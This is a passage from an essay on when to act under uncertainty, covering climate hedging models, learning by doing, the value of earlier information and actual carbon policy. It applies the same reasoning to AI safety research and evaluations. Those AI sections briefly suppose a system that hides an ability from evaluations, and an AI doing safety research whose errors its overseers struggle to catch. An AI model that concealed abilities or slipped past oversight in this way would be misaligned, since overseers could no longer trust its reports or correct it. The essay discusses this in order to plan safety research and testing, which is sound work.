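Waiting costs little if the limit is known to be 550 ppm, but the best early cut is at least twice as large if 550 is only the average of three possible limits. Hourcade (2010) later attributed this reversal to an uncertain target combined with a slow system. With a D of 50 and a 3% discount rate, the best cuts for the three limits, if each were known, are 24%, 7% and 3%. These average 11%, but the best cut when the limit is uncertain is 14%, because cutting too little costs more than cutting too much, as in the ten-unit example.

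Technology in this model improves by 1% a year regardless of what anyone does, so the case for early cuts depends entirely on inertia and the chance of a strict limit. Dumas et al. (2004) noted that the difficulty is then justifying one limit over another.

Inertia also varies between sectors of the economy. Lecocq, Hourcade and Ha-Duong found in *Decision making under uncertainty and inertia constraints* that the best level of cuts differs between sectors mainly because of this, especially after a twenty-year delay or if people underestimate how fast transport will grow. A single figure for the economy's early cut is therefore little help in deciding which sectors to start with.

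### Research and experience

Grubb also claimed that early emissions cuts make technology cheaper. Economists distinguish two ways technology might get cheaper, through research and through learning by doing. People can pay for research without cutting emissions, but learning by doing comes only from building and using the new equipment.

In the ten-unit example, the best early cut depends on why late cuts become cheaper. There is a 0.2 probability that the world will need to cut 10 units, and if late cuts cost the same as early ones, the best early cut is 1.67 units. If research will halve the cost of late cuts, the best early cut falls to 0.91, because waiting has become cheaper. If instead each unit of early cutting makes late cuts 5% cheaper, it rises to 1.82.

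In the second case, the best early cut would have been 1.54 if later costs had fallen by the same amount without any effort. The value of gaining experience raises it to 1.82. But if the world is certain to need the 10 units, the same rate of learning lowers the best early cut from 5 to 4.72. In this example, learning by doing favours a larger early cut only if the best early cut without it is less than a third of the total.

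Goulder and Mathai (2000), in *Optimal CO2 Abatement in the Presence of Induced Technological Change*, reached the same conclusion in a more general model. Progress through research justifies delaying some emissions cuts, while learning by doing can justify making cuts either earlier or later. In their simulations, the effect on timing was very weak.

Ha-Duong and his co-authors guessed that inertia and learning by doing together would justify larger early cuts than inertia alone. Schwoon and Tol built a model with both and found that learning by doing changed early cuts only slightly, and might even reduce them.

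More recent work gives learning by doing a larger role. Coppens, Dietz and Venmans (2025), in *Optimal climate policy under exogenous and endogenous technical change*, fitted a simple model to more than 700 scenarios from larger models, once assuming that costs fall with time alone and once assuming that they fall with experience. The amount worth spending at the start to avoid a ton of carbon dioxide differed by $73 between the two versions. Almost all of the difference was a subsidy for using clean technology, which is worthwhile because a firm's experience also helps its rivals.

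The same scenarios therefore support very different early policies, depending on why people think costs fell. Coppens and his co-authors also surveyed 22 families of climate models and found that most still assume technology improves by itself. Even when modellers included learning by doing, they often ignored the incentive it gives to start early.

### Why the measured benefit was so small

In *Induced technological change and the attractiveness of CO2 abatement policies*, Popp, Goulder and Schneider (1999) found that induced innovation made a 30% cut in total emissions nearly a quarter cheaper. They also warned that energy research has an opportunity cost, since the people who do it could have worked on something else.

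In *ENTICE*, Popp (2003) added energy research to Nordhaus's DICE model and based the effects of that research on patent data. The best carbon tax produced a gain of $1.74 trillion without innovation in response to the tax, and $1.88 trillion with it. Popp put the difference at 8.3% and concluded that models that leave out this innovation overstate the cost of the policy by that much. Innovation hardly changed the best tax, and lowered the temperature after a century by only 0.04%.

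Part of the reason is that the tax was only about $10 per ton of carbon in 2005, or 3.5% of the price of carbon fuel, which gave companies little incentive to do more research. Low damage estimates in a model lead to a low tax, and therefore to little induced innovation. When Popp held emissions at their 1995 level, innovation lowered the net cost by a smaller share, 5.6%, because the extra energy research displaced more research of other kinds.

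That displacement strongly affects the result. Popp assumed that half of new energy research replaced other research, and that a dollar of other research was worth four dollars of ordinary investment. Induced innovation can add as much as 43.6% to the gain from the best tax if energy research replaces no other research, but adds only 1.8% if it replaces other research dollar for dollar.

Popp's model also covered only improvements in energy efficiency. He pointed out that developing a carbon-free replacement for fossil fuel sooner might matter more, and that uncertainty about climate damage might make early research more valuable as insurance.

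*The Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models researchers who choose between improving clean and dirty technology. They profit more from improving the technology that is already ahead, so without a change in policy they keep improving the dirty one and the gap widens. A carbon tax and a research subsidy can redirect them to the clean one. If clean energy is a good enough substitute for dirty energy, the intervention can be temporary, but a government that waits faces a longer period of slow growth while clean technology catches up.

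This is an argument for early research subsidies more than for deep early cuts. It also relies on the assumption that existing knowledge makes new discoveries easier. Coppens and his co-authors point out that models with that assumption cannot reproduce how the costs of many technologies have fallen.

### What happened to solar panels and batteries

That pattern is the experience curve, on which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. We can't tell from the curve alone whether production causes the fall. If costs fall by 20% with each doubling and production grows by 30% a year, costs fall by about 8% a year. They would follow the same path if technical progress unrelated to production cut them by 8% a year.

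To separate the causes, researchers have to examine what changed in the product and the factory. In *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018) did this for solar modules, whose cost fell by about 97% between 1980 and 2012. They found that public and private research contributed most over the whole period, and that larger factories became nearly as important after 2001. They attributed roughly 60% of the fall to policies that expanded the market and so encouraged companies to do research and build on a larger scale.

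Batteries are a more mixed case. The price of lithium-ion cells also fell by about 97% after they went on sale in 1991. *Determinants of lithium-ion battery technology cost decline* (Ziegler, Song and Trancik, 2021) attributed most of the fall in cost between the late 1990s and the early 2010s to research, especially in chemistry and materials. Many early buyers made portable electronics and weren't buying batteries for climate reasons. Their demand made electric cars cheaper to develop, but car makers still needed batteries with more capacity and power. Producing electric cars in large numbers speeds up those improvements.

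Solar power therefore fits Grubb's account well, while the early history of batteries gives some support to those who expected useful technology to arrive anyway. Neither case proves that early deployment always lowers later costs. Nuclear power also received decades of government support, yet its plants became more expensive to build in several countries.

### When to do AI safety research

The same question of timing arises in AI safety research, which looks for ways to make AI systems do what people intend and to detect when they do not. In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, Ord (2014) asked when a given amount of work on existential risks does the most good. Work done long before a danger arrives may address the wrong problem, because nobody yet knows the details. But early work can set the direction of a field, improve people's skills, attract more people, or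 start a series of steps that must be done in order. Ord thought in terms of decades and recommended doing more of this groundwork first and more research on specific risks later.

Work that has to happen in sequence is the hardest to catch up on. Ten six-month experiments take five years if each depends on the result of the one before, however many people a laboratory hires. A laboratory that starts late can run all ten at once only if they are independent.

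Training researchers also takes time. If each researcher can train one newcomer every three years, a field of 100 people grows to 800 in nine years. A government that offers generous funding in the ninth year cannot buy that growth if nobody has begun the training.

A third reason to start early is to influence designs before they spread. Grubb gave the example of hydrocarbon refrigerators, which Central European firms developed in the 1930s. Work on them dwindled once chlorofluorocarbons took over the market, and hardly anyone resumed it until governments phased those chemicals out. A safety method could be neglected in the same way if developers build their products and training systems around a design that cannot use it.

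But AI designs change much faster than power plants. This makes a bad choice easier to correct, but safety work on one design may be useless for the next. Researchers in 2014 could not experiment on the language models of the 2020s. Systems closer to the dangerous ones are better to study, which is an advantage of waiting.

The other main argument for waiting is that AI may eventually do much of the safety research itself. Suppose a funder has 100 units to spend, and automation will make each unit spent later go ten times as far. The best amount to spend early depends on how the early and the later work combine:

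| How the work combines | Best early spending without automation | With automation |
|---|---|---|
| Later work can fully replace early work (total = early + later) | Any amount | 0 |
| Each makes the other more valuable (total = early × later) | 50 | 50 |
| Later work needs an equal amount of early work (total = the smaller of the two) | 50 | 91 |

Automation justifies spending nothing now only if it can replace everything people would have done earlier. In the second case, a tenfold gain doesn't change the best split. In the third, the same gain makes early work the bottleneck, so most of the money should go to it.

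Safety research probably includes all three kinds. Trying thousands of small variations on a known method can wait for automation, but learning to judge whether an automated researcher's results are correct has to come first. Otherwise, a laboratory that produces ten times as many results may just produce ten times as many plausible mistakes. The problem is worse if the system doing the research is also the one whose reliability is in doubt, since it might make errors that its overseers would struggle to catch.

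An AI system that can speed up safety research can probably speed up other AI research too, so there may be little time to use cheap automated safety work before more dangerous systems arrive. If automation comes too late, a funder who saved everything for that period will have funded no safety work before those systems arrive.

### Who will want safety research

Clean energy became cheap partly because governments created demand for it. In *Induced technological change and climate policy*, Goulder (2004) explained why markets alone provide too little clean technology. Firms cannot keep all the benefits of their research, since some of the knowledge spreads to others, and people who burn fossil fuel do not pay for the harm it does. He argued that research subsidies address the first problem and carbon taxes or limits address the second, so using both costs less than relying on one.

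Both problems exist in AI. A developer that publishes a safety method helps its competitors, and most of the victims of a catastrophe would be neither its customers nor its shareholders. Still, businesses will pay for some results of safety research, such as a system that follows instructions and keeps their data private, much as phone makers once paid for better batteries. That demand alone can improve everyday reliability, but few customers will pay extra to prevent a rare disaster that would mostly harm other people.

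Regulation could create the missing demand for research into safeguards, because developers who had to demonstrate certain safeguards before releasing a system would have a reason to pay for that research. Advance notice of the requirement would also help them. Goulder reported illustrative results in which announcing a carbon tax of $25 per ton ten years ahead lowered its economic cost by about a third. Popp's results suggest that a very weak requirement would lead to very little research.

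Demand is less effective when buyers cannot tell whether a product works. A solar company can measure the power from a new panel the same day. A safeguard against a rare catastrophe may seem to work for years only because nothing has tested it, and companies trying to meet a rule cheaply might get better at passing the required test without making their systems safer. For this kind of risk, research into measurement has to come before regulation can drive progress in safety as subsidies did in solar power.

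Early action on climate and on AI also differs in what people learn from it. Installing a solar panel both cuts emissions and gives the installer experience. Delaying the release of an AI system may reduce risk for a while, but it makes later safety cheaper only if people use the extra time to research how to build safer systems.

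## What is earlier knowledge worth?

Research helps only if the results arrive in time to change what people do. Economists call the fall in expected cost from acting on those results the value of information. A planner who will eventually learn the truth anyway gains only from learning it sooner, so a faster answer is worth no more than that gain.

### The ten-unit example again

The expected value of perfect information compares the two decision trees:

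value of perfect information = expected cost of act then learn − expected cost of learn then act

In the earlier example, with a 0.2 probability of needing the cuts and a catch-up cost of 1, the best hedge costs 16.7 on average, while a planner who knows from the start whether the cuts are needed pays 10. That knowledge is therefore worth 16.7 − 10 = 6.7, which is the most the planner should pay for a study that provides it before the first cut. Early knowledge is worth more when late correction is expensive. If the catch-up cost is 10, its value rises to 66.7 − 18.2 = 48.5.

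With p for the probability of the bad state and k for the catch-up cost, the general formula in this example is:

value = 100 × p × (1 − p) × k² / ((1 + pk) × (1 + k))

Earlier knowledge is worth nothing when p is 0 or 1, because the planner already knows the answer. It is also worth little when the bad state is very unlikely. At a probability of 1%, its value is 0.5 if k is 1 and 8.2 if k is 10.

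Information has no value if it could not change any decision. If a law already fixes the size of the first cut, learning the state before that cut saves the planner nothing. In Webster's model, even certainty of high damage left the first decision unchanged, so learning the damage alone before that decision, instead of just after it, would have had no value.

The value also depends on what the planner would do without the early answer:

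| Without early knowledge, the planner | Value of knowing at the start, k = 1 | Value of knowing at the start, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| hedges, then learns | 6.7 | 48.5 |
| waits, then learns | 10 | 181.8 |
| never learns, and so makes the whole cut | 40 | 72.7 |

If catching up is expensive, the same fact is worth nearly four times as much to a planner who would otherwise do nothing as to one who would hedge. Published climate estimates use all three comparisons, which is one reason they range from billions of dollars to trillions.

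### Billions of dollars

Yohe used the first comparison in his 1996 study, with the planner learning the truth in either 1995 or 2020. On the middle emissions path, learning the climate sensitivity early had a present value of $0.7 billion, and learning the damage early had a present value of $19.7 billion, both in 1990 dollars. Yohe gave each extreme a 5% chance.

Earlier knowledge of damage was worth far more than earlier knowledge of climate sensitivity because it would change policy far more. In 2020, a planner would charge $8 per ton of carbon in the ordinary case, about $16 if they knew that only climate sensitivity was high, and $60 if they knew that only damage was high.

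Early knowledge was worth $5.3 billion if the probability that both risks are extreme was 0.25%, and $91 billion if it was 5%. The larger sum was about 0.4% of the world's output in 1990. Whether the two risks are linked, which has long been disputed, therefore changes the value of research by a factor of about 17.

Yohe also found that information can be worth more when fossil fuels are easier to replace. Knowing about damage was worth $48.6 billion on one path with easy replacement, although emissions on that path were lower than on the middle one. This is consistent with the ten-unit example, where information was worth more when late cuts were expensive. Early cuts stay cheap in that example, so the planner can act on an early answer. If fossil fuels are hard to replace at any date, people can do less with the information whenever it comes.

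Nordhaus and Popp (1997), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, used a version of Nordhaus's model with probabilities attached to its unknown quantities. They valued better information in five ways, for all the unknowns together and for each one separately. They estimated that resolving the uncertainty sooner is worth between $1 billion and $2 billion for each year gained. Yohe's planner learns 25 years early, so his $19.7 billion for damage comes to about $0.8 billion a year, slightly below that range.

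Peck and Teisberg (1993), in *Summary of global warming uncertainties and the value of information*, similarly found with the CETA model that resolving the uncertainty would eventually be worth a great deal compared with research budgets at the time, but that resolving it immediately was not worth much more than resolving it later. Their planner already follows the best policy under uncertainty, so a delay in learning costs less than it would if the planner were doing nothing.

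### Trillions of dollars

Later estimates are much larger. In *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems* (2016), Cooke, Golub and colleagues valued CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission that would measure the climate more accurately than existing instruments.

Natural variation and instrument drift both make it harder to measure a warming trend from satellites. A longer record reduces both problems. By the formula Cooke and colleagues used, doubling the length of the record cuts the uncertainty about the trend by about 65%. With a more accurate instrument, a shorter record gives the same confidence.

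They put a monetary value on earlier knowledge by assuming a decision rule. The world has no climate policy until its instruments show, with 95% confidence, that warming exceeds 0.2°C per decade. It then switches to whichever of three lower-emissions paths has the greatest expected net benefit. If climate sensitivity is between about 3.4 and 4.7°C, CLARREO provides that evidence in 2040. The existing instruments would provide it by then only if the sensitivity were above 8.5°C.

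At a discount rate of 3%, the earlier signal is worth $9 trillion in 2008 dollars. At 2.5% it is worth $16.7 trillion, and at 5% only $1.07 trillion. All three figures rely on the further assumption that by 2020 scientists would have found a way to greatly reduce uncertainty about how particles in the air affect temperature.

This is the second comparison in the table, because the world does nothing until it gets the signal. Much of the $9 trillion comes from leaving a bad policy sooner, so a world that had already started to cut emissions would gain less. The estimate also assumes that governments everywhere respond at once and choose well.

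Accurate information can be harmful when a fixed rule determines the response. If the world is committed to switching to the strictest of the three paths, and the discount rate is 5%, the better satellite makes it $1.2 trillion worse off. At that rate, the cuts cost more than the damage they prevent, so an earlier signal only starts a bad policy sooner. People who could choose freely after the news would ignore it.

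Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge estimated the value of halving, rather than eliminating, uncertainty about the transient climate response, which is the warming after 70 years in which carbon dioxide rises by 1% a year. Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015) reports his estimates as $10.3 trillion if governments could adjust emissions by 2020 and $9.7 trillion if they could do so by 2030. Ten years of delay therefore reduces the value by only 6%, or about $60 billion for each year of delay. This fits Peck and Teisberg's finding that the answer need not be immediate.

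*The value of knowledge accumulation on climate sensitivity uncertainty* (Mori and Shiogama, 2018) uses the third comparison, which compares learning with never learning. It takes this definition from Manne and Richels. Its model starts with eight equally likely values of climate sensitivity, from 2.3 to 4.7°C. In the case with learning, observations narrow these to three neighbouring values by 2040 and two by 2050.

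| Limit on warming | Gain from knowing at the start, as a share of world output in 2000–2100 | Gain from learning gradually |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5°C | 0.8% | 0.75% |
| 2°C | 3.9% | 2.2% |

Gradual learning brings 93% of the gain from knowing at the start under the looser limit, but only 56% under the tighter one, because less can still be changed by the time the answer is known. The ten-unit example shows the same pattern. Learning after the first cut brings 83% of the full gain when k is 1, but only a third when k is 10.

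The percentages are less reliable than the pattern. Mori and Shiogama did not discount, so a dollar in 2100 counts as much as a dollar in 2000. Their model could not keep warming below 2°C at the two highest climate sensitivities, so Mori and Shiogama allowed 2.5°C in those cases.

### Comparison with research spending

The world was spending about $4 billion a year on climate observation, according to Scientia (2018), so tripling that would cost another $8 billion a year. Cooke and his colleagues put the loss from each year of delay in improving the observations at $250 billion, about thirty times that cost. They based this figure on their first estimate, in *Value of Information for Climate Observing Systems* (2013), which counted the damage avoided but left out the cost of cutting emissions.

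The two sets of estimates lead to opposite advice about such a programme. Suppose the tripled spending continues for ten years, at an extra cost of $80 billion. If each year of earlier knowledge is worth $250 billion, the programme pays for itself by bringing the answer forward by about four months. At Nordhaus and Popp's $1 billion to $2 billion a year, it would have to bring the answer forward by 40 to 80 years. Inflation and higher damage estimates explain some of the gap, but most of the rest probably comes from different assumptions about what the world does in the meantime.

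The real world is somewhere between these cases. Governments did not follow the best hedge, so better information might do more good than Nordhaus and Popp's figure implies. But governments have never promised to act on a satellite signal. If there were only a 1% chance that they would respond as Cooke and colleagues assumed, the $9 trillion would shrink to $90 billion. That is still more than the $80 billion in the example, so better measurement can be worthwhile even if governments are not very reliable.

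Research on a possible remedy can also be valuable. *The value of information about solar geoengineering* (2022) examines proposals to cool the Earth by reflecting some sunlight into space. It estimates that reducing uncertainty about these proposals is worth about as much as reducing uncertainty about climate sensitivity, and that the benefits of a large research programme could be more than a thousand times its cost. Most of the benefit comes from lower climate damage, and a minority from being able to cut emissions more slowly. Having too little confidence in the method can be as costly as having too much, so research that merely made people more cautious could leave them worse off.

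### Which uncertainty to study

Nordhaus and Popp found that 75% of the value of better knowledge came from learning two quantities, the damage from climate change and the cost of reducing emissions. All other unknowns, including the physics of the climate, accounted for the rest. Yohe's results for damage are similar. Peck and Teisberg found that the value was more evenly split, with learning the cost of warming nearly as important as learning its extent.

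The value of physical knowledge depends on how damage rises with warming. If damage is proportional to warming, an extra ton of emissions is about 1.9 times as harmful when climate sensitivity is 4.8°C as when it is 2.5°C. If damage rises with the cube of warming, the ton is about seven times as harmful, so learning the sensitivity would change policy much more.

But the most valuable answer isn't always the best one to pay for, because funders also have to weigh the chance of getting it. Engineers can calculate how much sooner a better satellite would detect a warming trend, but nobody can calculate how much sooner a new study would tell us what 3°C of warming would cost the world in 2100.

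### What an estimate for AI would need

Putting a value on AI safety research, or on tests of AI systems, requires the same information: which decision the result might change, how likely each possible state is beforehand, how often the test is wrong, and whether the result will arrive while people can still act on it.

In an illustrative example, a developer can release a new system now or spend some months adding safeguards, at a cost of 10. There is a 5% chance that the system is dangerous, in which case releasing it without safeguards would cause harm of 100. The expected harm from releasing it now is 5, which is less than the cost of the safeguards, so without more information the developer releases it now.

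The developer could first run an evaluation, a test of what the system can do. Suppose that it flags 80% of dangerous systems and wrongly flags 10% of safe ones, and that the developer delays only if the system is flagged. The expected cost is then:

- dangerous and flagged: 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4
- dangerous but missed: 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1
- safe but flagged: 0.95 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.95

The total is 2.35, so the evaluation is worth 5 − 2.35 = 2.65 before subtracting its own cost. A perfect evaluation would be worth 4.5. The next table changes one feature of the illustration at a time.

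| Change | Value of the evaluation |
|---|---|
| None | 2.65 |
| It wrongly flags 30% of safe systems | 0.75 |
| The result comes after release, when a quarter of the harm has happened, and the developer can withdraw the system | 1.65 |
| The result comes after release, and nobody can withdraw the system | 0 |
| The chance of danger is 0.1% | 0 |
| The chance of danger is 50% | 0 |

The last two rows are zero for opposite reasons. A developer who thinks the chance of danger is 0.1% should release the system even if the evaluation flags it, because the flag raises that chance only to 0.8%. A developer who thinks the chance is 50% should add the safeguards even after a clean result, because the chance of danger is still 18%. The evaluation is useful only to a developer whose estimate is between these two and whose decision depends on the result.

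The cost of the safeguards also matters, as the cost of cutting emissions did in Nordhaus and Popp's analysis. If the developer learned that the delay would cost 2 instead of 10, it would do better to add the safeguards even without an evaluation. Studying the cost of restraint can therefore be worth as much as studying the danger.

The 80% detection rate is the hardest number to estimate. To measure how often an evaluation catches dangerous systems, researchers need systems they already know are dangerous. They can build artificial cases, such as a system trained to hide an ability, but real dangerous systems may be different. If the evaluation catches only 40% of dangerous systems, its value in the illustration falls from 2.65 to 0.85.

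### A trial with laboratory novices

Some developers and governments worry that AI systems could help people without training make biological weapons. In February 2026, Hong and co-authors reported a randomised trial that tested whether AI help made novices more successful in the laboratory. Four of the 77 participants with AI help (5.2%) succeeded on the main outcome, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

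With so few successes, the result is much better evidence against a huge effect than against a moderate one. If AI help makes no difference, four successes against five are about two and a half times as likely as they would be if it doubled the success rate, and hundreds of times as likely as they would be if it raised the rate tenfold.

Suppose a developer would restrict its system's answers on biology if it thought the chance of a doubling was above 10%. If it had put that chance at 20% before the trial, the result would lower its estimate to about 9%, and it would no longer consider the restriction worthwhile. If it had started at 50%, its estimate would fall only to 29%, and it would keep the restriction. On these assumptions, the result changes the decision only for a developer whose initial estimate was between 10% and about 21%.

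The value of paying for the trial, though, depends on all the results it might have produced. If AI help had raised success on the main outcome to 50%, a developer who had thought the risk negligible would have had a strong reason to add safeguards. That possibility could justify the cost of the trial even for someone who expected no effect. A doubling would have been less persuasive. If ten people had succeeded with AI help, compared with the five who succeeded without it, the evidence would have favored a doubling over no effect by only a little more than two to one.

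The timing of the result limits which decisions it could affect. The participants used systems from mid-2025, so a report in February 2026 came too late to inform the decision to release them. It could still affect whether developers kept the restrictions on those systems, or how much weight they gave to written biology tests when judging later ones. The result is weaker evidence about newer, more capable systems, or about how much systems help people who already have laboratory training. Developers who want to use such trials for release decisions have to run them before release, and again when systems have improved enough to make the old result doubtful.

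An easier task could also have produced more successes, and so a clearer comparison, with the same number of participants. If about a third of each group had succeeded, the result would have made a doubling dozens of times less likely than no effect. But an easier task is also further from the dangerous work people worry about.

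## What became of the advice in actual climate policy?

The modellers of the 1990s recommended a small carbon price that rises over time, research on climate and energy, energy savings that pay for themselves, and readiness to change course. Hardly any government did all of this. World emissions still grew about as much as the modellers had advised, because that growth required no action.

### The energy tax of 1993

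In his first weeks in office, President Bill Clinton proposed a tax on fuels based mainly on their energy content. It became known as the BTU tax, after the British thermal unit. At its full rates, the tax would have been about 26 cents per million BTU on coal and gas and about 60 cents on oil. That is roughly $10 per ton of carbon for coal, $18 for gas and $30 for oil. The tax was poorly targeted, since its rate per ton of carbon was lowest for coal, the fuel with the most carbon. But even the rate for coal matched the top of the range that most of the seven models gave for 2000.

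The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade association, paid the economist David Montgomery to study the tax. According to *Weaponizing economics* (Franta, 2021), Montgomery predicted that it would cut output by $73 billion and eliminate nearly 400,000 jobs by 1998. The institute and its allies then set up a group that spent millions of dollars campaigning against the tax in the states of vulnerable Democratic senators. The House passed the tax, but the Senate dropped it, and Congress settled for raising the tax on motor fuel by 4.3 cents a gallon. That increase equals about $18 per ton of carbon, more than the recommended tax in most of the models, but it did not apply to coal.

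Three years later, Schmalensee wrote in *Greenhouse Policy Architectures and Institutions* (1996) that neither Bush nor Clinton had gone beyond research and voluntary measures. He thought no government had yet imposed burdensome restrictions on its citizens because of climate change, although Finland, Sweden and Norway had been taxing carbon since the start of the decade.

### Kyoto and the American withdrawal

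In 1995, governments agreed in Berlin to negotiate emissions ceilings for rich countries within two years, with no new limits for developing countries. This policy differed from the modellers' hedge because it fixed quantities instead of a price and exempted the countries that produced about half of the world's emissions.

*Needed*, an essay by Jacoby, Prinn and Schmalensee from the months before the Kyoto meeting, examined one of the toughest proposals, a cut in rich countries' emissions to 15% below 1990 levels by 2010. Even if those countries held emissions at that level through 2100, projected warming by then would fall by only about 20% in a mid-range forecast. The essay called instead for investment in new technology and in institutions that could tighten or relax the effort as the science changed. Its example was the world trade regime, which had taken fifty years to build.

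In July 1997, the Senate voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd and Chuck Hagel. It opposed any treaty that limited rich countries' emissions without also limiting those of developing countries in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. The Clinton administration signed the Kyoto Protocol the next year but never sent it to the Senate for approval. In 2001, President George W. Bush pulled out of the protocol, citing the cost. He replaced it with a voluntary programme that, as Franta notes, aimed only to slow the growth of emissions.

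Many economists who favoured a moderate hedge also disliked Kyoto, so their advice was compatible with rejecting the treaty, but not with replacing it with voluntary measures alone. A tax of a few dollars per ton was available throughout, but neither Congress nor the president adopted it.

### What the world charges for carbon

The European Union started the first large carbon market in 2005. It capped the emissions of power plants and factories and let their owners trade permits. Governments handed out too many permits, and companies could not save them for the next period, so the price fell from about €30 in 2006 to almost nothing in 2007. It fell again, to below €5, in 2013, after a recession had reduced demand. The EU later withheld surplus permits from the market, and in 2023 the price briefly passed €100. The modellers had also wanted the price to rise, but along a smooth path that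 companies could plan for.

Carbon pricing has spread since then. In 2010, carbon prices covered 7% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, according to Our World in Data's *How much are people across the world paying for their carbon emissions*. The World Bank's *Direct carbon pricing covers nearly one third of global emissions* (2026) counts 87 pricing policies, which cover just over 29% of all greenhouse gas emissions at an average of nearly $21 per ton of carbon dioxide. If the other 71% is counted at a price of zero, the average over all emissions is about $6 per ton.

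The table compares these prices with the recommended ones, all per ton of carbon dioxide. The recommended prices are in approximate 2025 dollars, and the older ones are ranges partly because American price indexes give different figures for inflation since 1990.

| | Price |
|---|---|
| Recommended by most of the seven models for 2000 | $3–7 |
| Recommended by Yohe for 2020 | $9–13 |
| Recommended by Barrage and Nordhaus for 2025 | about $73 |
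| Charged on average in Europe and Central Asia | $68 |
| Charged on average where there is a price | $21 |
| Charged on average over all emissions | $6 |

The world's average carbon price has therefore reached roughly the level that the modeling studies recommended for 2000, a quarter of a century late. It is also less efficient than the price they recommended, because some emitters pay a great deal and most pay nothing. The models used the same price for everyone, so that people would make the cheapest cuts first, wherever those were.

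Governments can also abolish carbon prices. H2 Bulletin's *Global carbon pricing revenues top US$107bn as ETS markets strengthen* reports that carbon tax revenue fell 20% in 2025, largely because Canada abolished its federal fuel charge that April.

### Research, efficiency and changing course

Funding research should have been an easy part of the advice to follow, since it imposes no limits on anyone. "Politicians love to call for more research instead of more regulation," Jacoby and colleagues wrote, but they saw only a tiny and shrinking commitment to clean technology in the countries best able to develop it. Public spending on energy research in the industrialised countries peaked around 1980, after the oil shocks, and had fallen by about half in real terms by the late 1990s. It recovered after 2000. In 2015, twenty governments promised to double their spending on clean energy research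 within five years, but together they fell well short.

Efficiency measures were uneven. The American fuel economy standard for new passenger cars stayed at 27.5 miles per gallon from 1990 to 2010, and for several of those years Congress forbade the government to raise it.

Some governments supported solar power much more than the models suggested. From 2000, Germany guaranteed high prices for solar electricity when it was still very expensive, and other countries, including China, later subsidised it too. The hedging models gave no reason to buy panels early, but the larger market helped make them cheap, so this support probably did more for later emissions cuts than the package's small tax would have done.

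The Paris Agreement of 2015 comes closest to the adjustable policy that the modellers wanted. Countries set their own targets and submit new ones every five years, so they can respond to what they learn. But American policy has followed elections more closely than evidence. The United States joined the agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and began to leave again in 2025.

### Emissions up to 2020

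All seven teams' hedges let world emissions grow until 2020, so growth alone does not show that governments ignored the advice. In Yohe's hedge, emissions reached 9.0 billion tons of carbon in 2020. Actual emissions from fossil fuels and cement were about 10 billion tons in 2019 and 9.5 billion in 2020, when the pandemic closed much of the economy. Emissions were thus within about a tenth of Yohe's figure, even though the world had hardly any carbon price.

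This is partly because economies emitted less carbon per dollar of output than the modellers had expected. The 1992 version of DICE greatly underestimated world output in 2015, yet it overestimated emissions. It forecast the concentration of carbon dioxide almost exactly, and its warming forecast was only 0.06°C too high.

But the hedge also included preparing to cut emissions sharply if the evidence by 2020 was bad. A world that had charged for carbon and paid for research since 1995 would have been better prepared to do this than one that had followed the same emissions path by default. Actual emissions were slightly higher in 2025 than in 2019.

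### Did the answer arrive in 2020?

The seven teams had expected a clear answer on climate sensitivity and damage just after 2020. Researchers have made real progress on climate sensitivity, halving the width of the estimated range between 1996 and 2021. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C in its 1996 report, with a best estimate of 2.5°C. Its 2021 report gives a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C, with a best estimate of 3°C.

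Most of the values scientists ruled out were low ones, which would have been good news. Yohe's extreme value, 4.8°C, represented the worst 5% of what experts thought possible in the 1990s. The 2021 report also gives a wider range of 2 to 5°C, which has a 90% chance of containing the true value and still includes 4.8°C. A planner who had waited until 2021 to find out whether the world was in the extreme state would have learned that it probably wasn't, as experts had already said in the 1990s.

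Damage matters more for policy, and economists agree less about it. In December 2025, *Nature* retracted a paper by Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz, which had estimated that climate change would cost the world $38 trillion a year by the middle of the century. The three accepted that the errors were too large for a correction. *You Can't Trust 'Climate Economics'* (Pielke 2026) argues that the problem extends beyond this paper, and asks whether anyone can measure the economic effect of climate from historical records. That is a fair question about the method, but a failed estimate is not evidence that the damage is small.

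Another paper put the social cost of carbon at $1,056 per ton of carbon dioxide. Breakthrough Journal's *When Activist Research Contradicts the Consensus* objects that this is far outside the range of earlier estimates and relies on questionable extrapolation, and notes that the paper had not yet been peer-reviewed. The figure is sixteen times the $66 that Barrage and Nordhaus calculated for current policies, and six times what DICE gives at a discount rate of 2%.

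At the other extreme, a review that the US Department of Energy published in July 2025 called warming "less damaging economically than commonly believed" and suggested that efforts to limit it could do more harm than good. *Environmental economists respond to Trump administration climate report* (Salata Institute, 2025) describes a comment in which a group of economists rejected the department's claim that the social cost of carbon rests on arbitrary assumptions, and said that careful empirical work supports this measure. They also objected to comparing climate damage with unrelated trends to make it look small. The policy question is whether cutting a ton of emissions does more good than it costs, and the size of other changes in the economy doesn't affect the answer.

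In the seven teams' extreme case, damage was 7.8 times the ordinary level. Published estimates of the harm from a ton of carbon dioxide still differ by about that much or more, although some of the difference comes from discounting. So the uncertainty about damage remains unresolved, five years after the date by which the decision tree had it resolved.

Instead, recommended carbon prices rose gradually. For the ordinary case in the best-known model, Barrage and Nordhaus recommend a 2025 price equal to roughly $110 to $130 per ton of carbon in 1990 dollars. In the 1996 exercise, prices exceeded $100 after 2020 only if both climate sensitivity and damage proved extreme.

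The teams expected to learn too soon, but whether that made their hedge too small depends on the model. In the model by Ha-Duong and his co-authors, later learning called for larger early cuts, but in Webster's, the prospect of learning hardly ever changed the first decision. The low damage estimates were probably a bigger mistake than the assumed date of learning.

### The industry's economists

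Some economists favoured delay before anyone had built a hedging model. In a 1983 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, Nordhaus wrote that adapting to a hotter world, or modifying the climate, was likely to be more economical than a tax on fossil fuels. Thomas Schelling of Harvard took a similar view. Franta, a historian then at Stanford, points out that neither supported this with a detailed analysis, and that the Reagan administration used the report to promote coal. When Nordhaus did the analysis in 1991, it gave a positive price for carbon, so in his case formal modelling was a step towards action.

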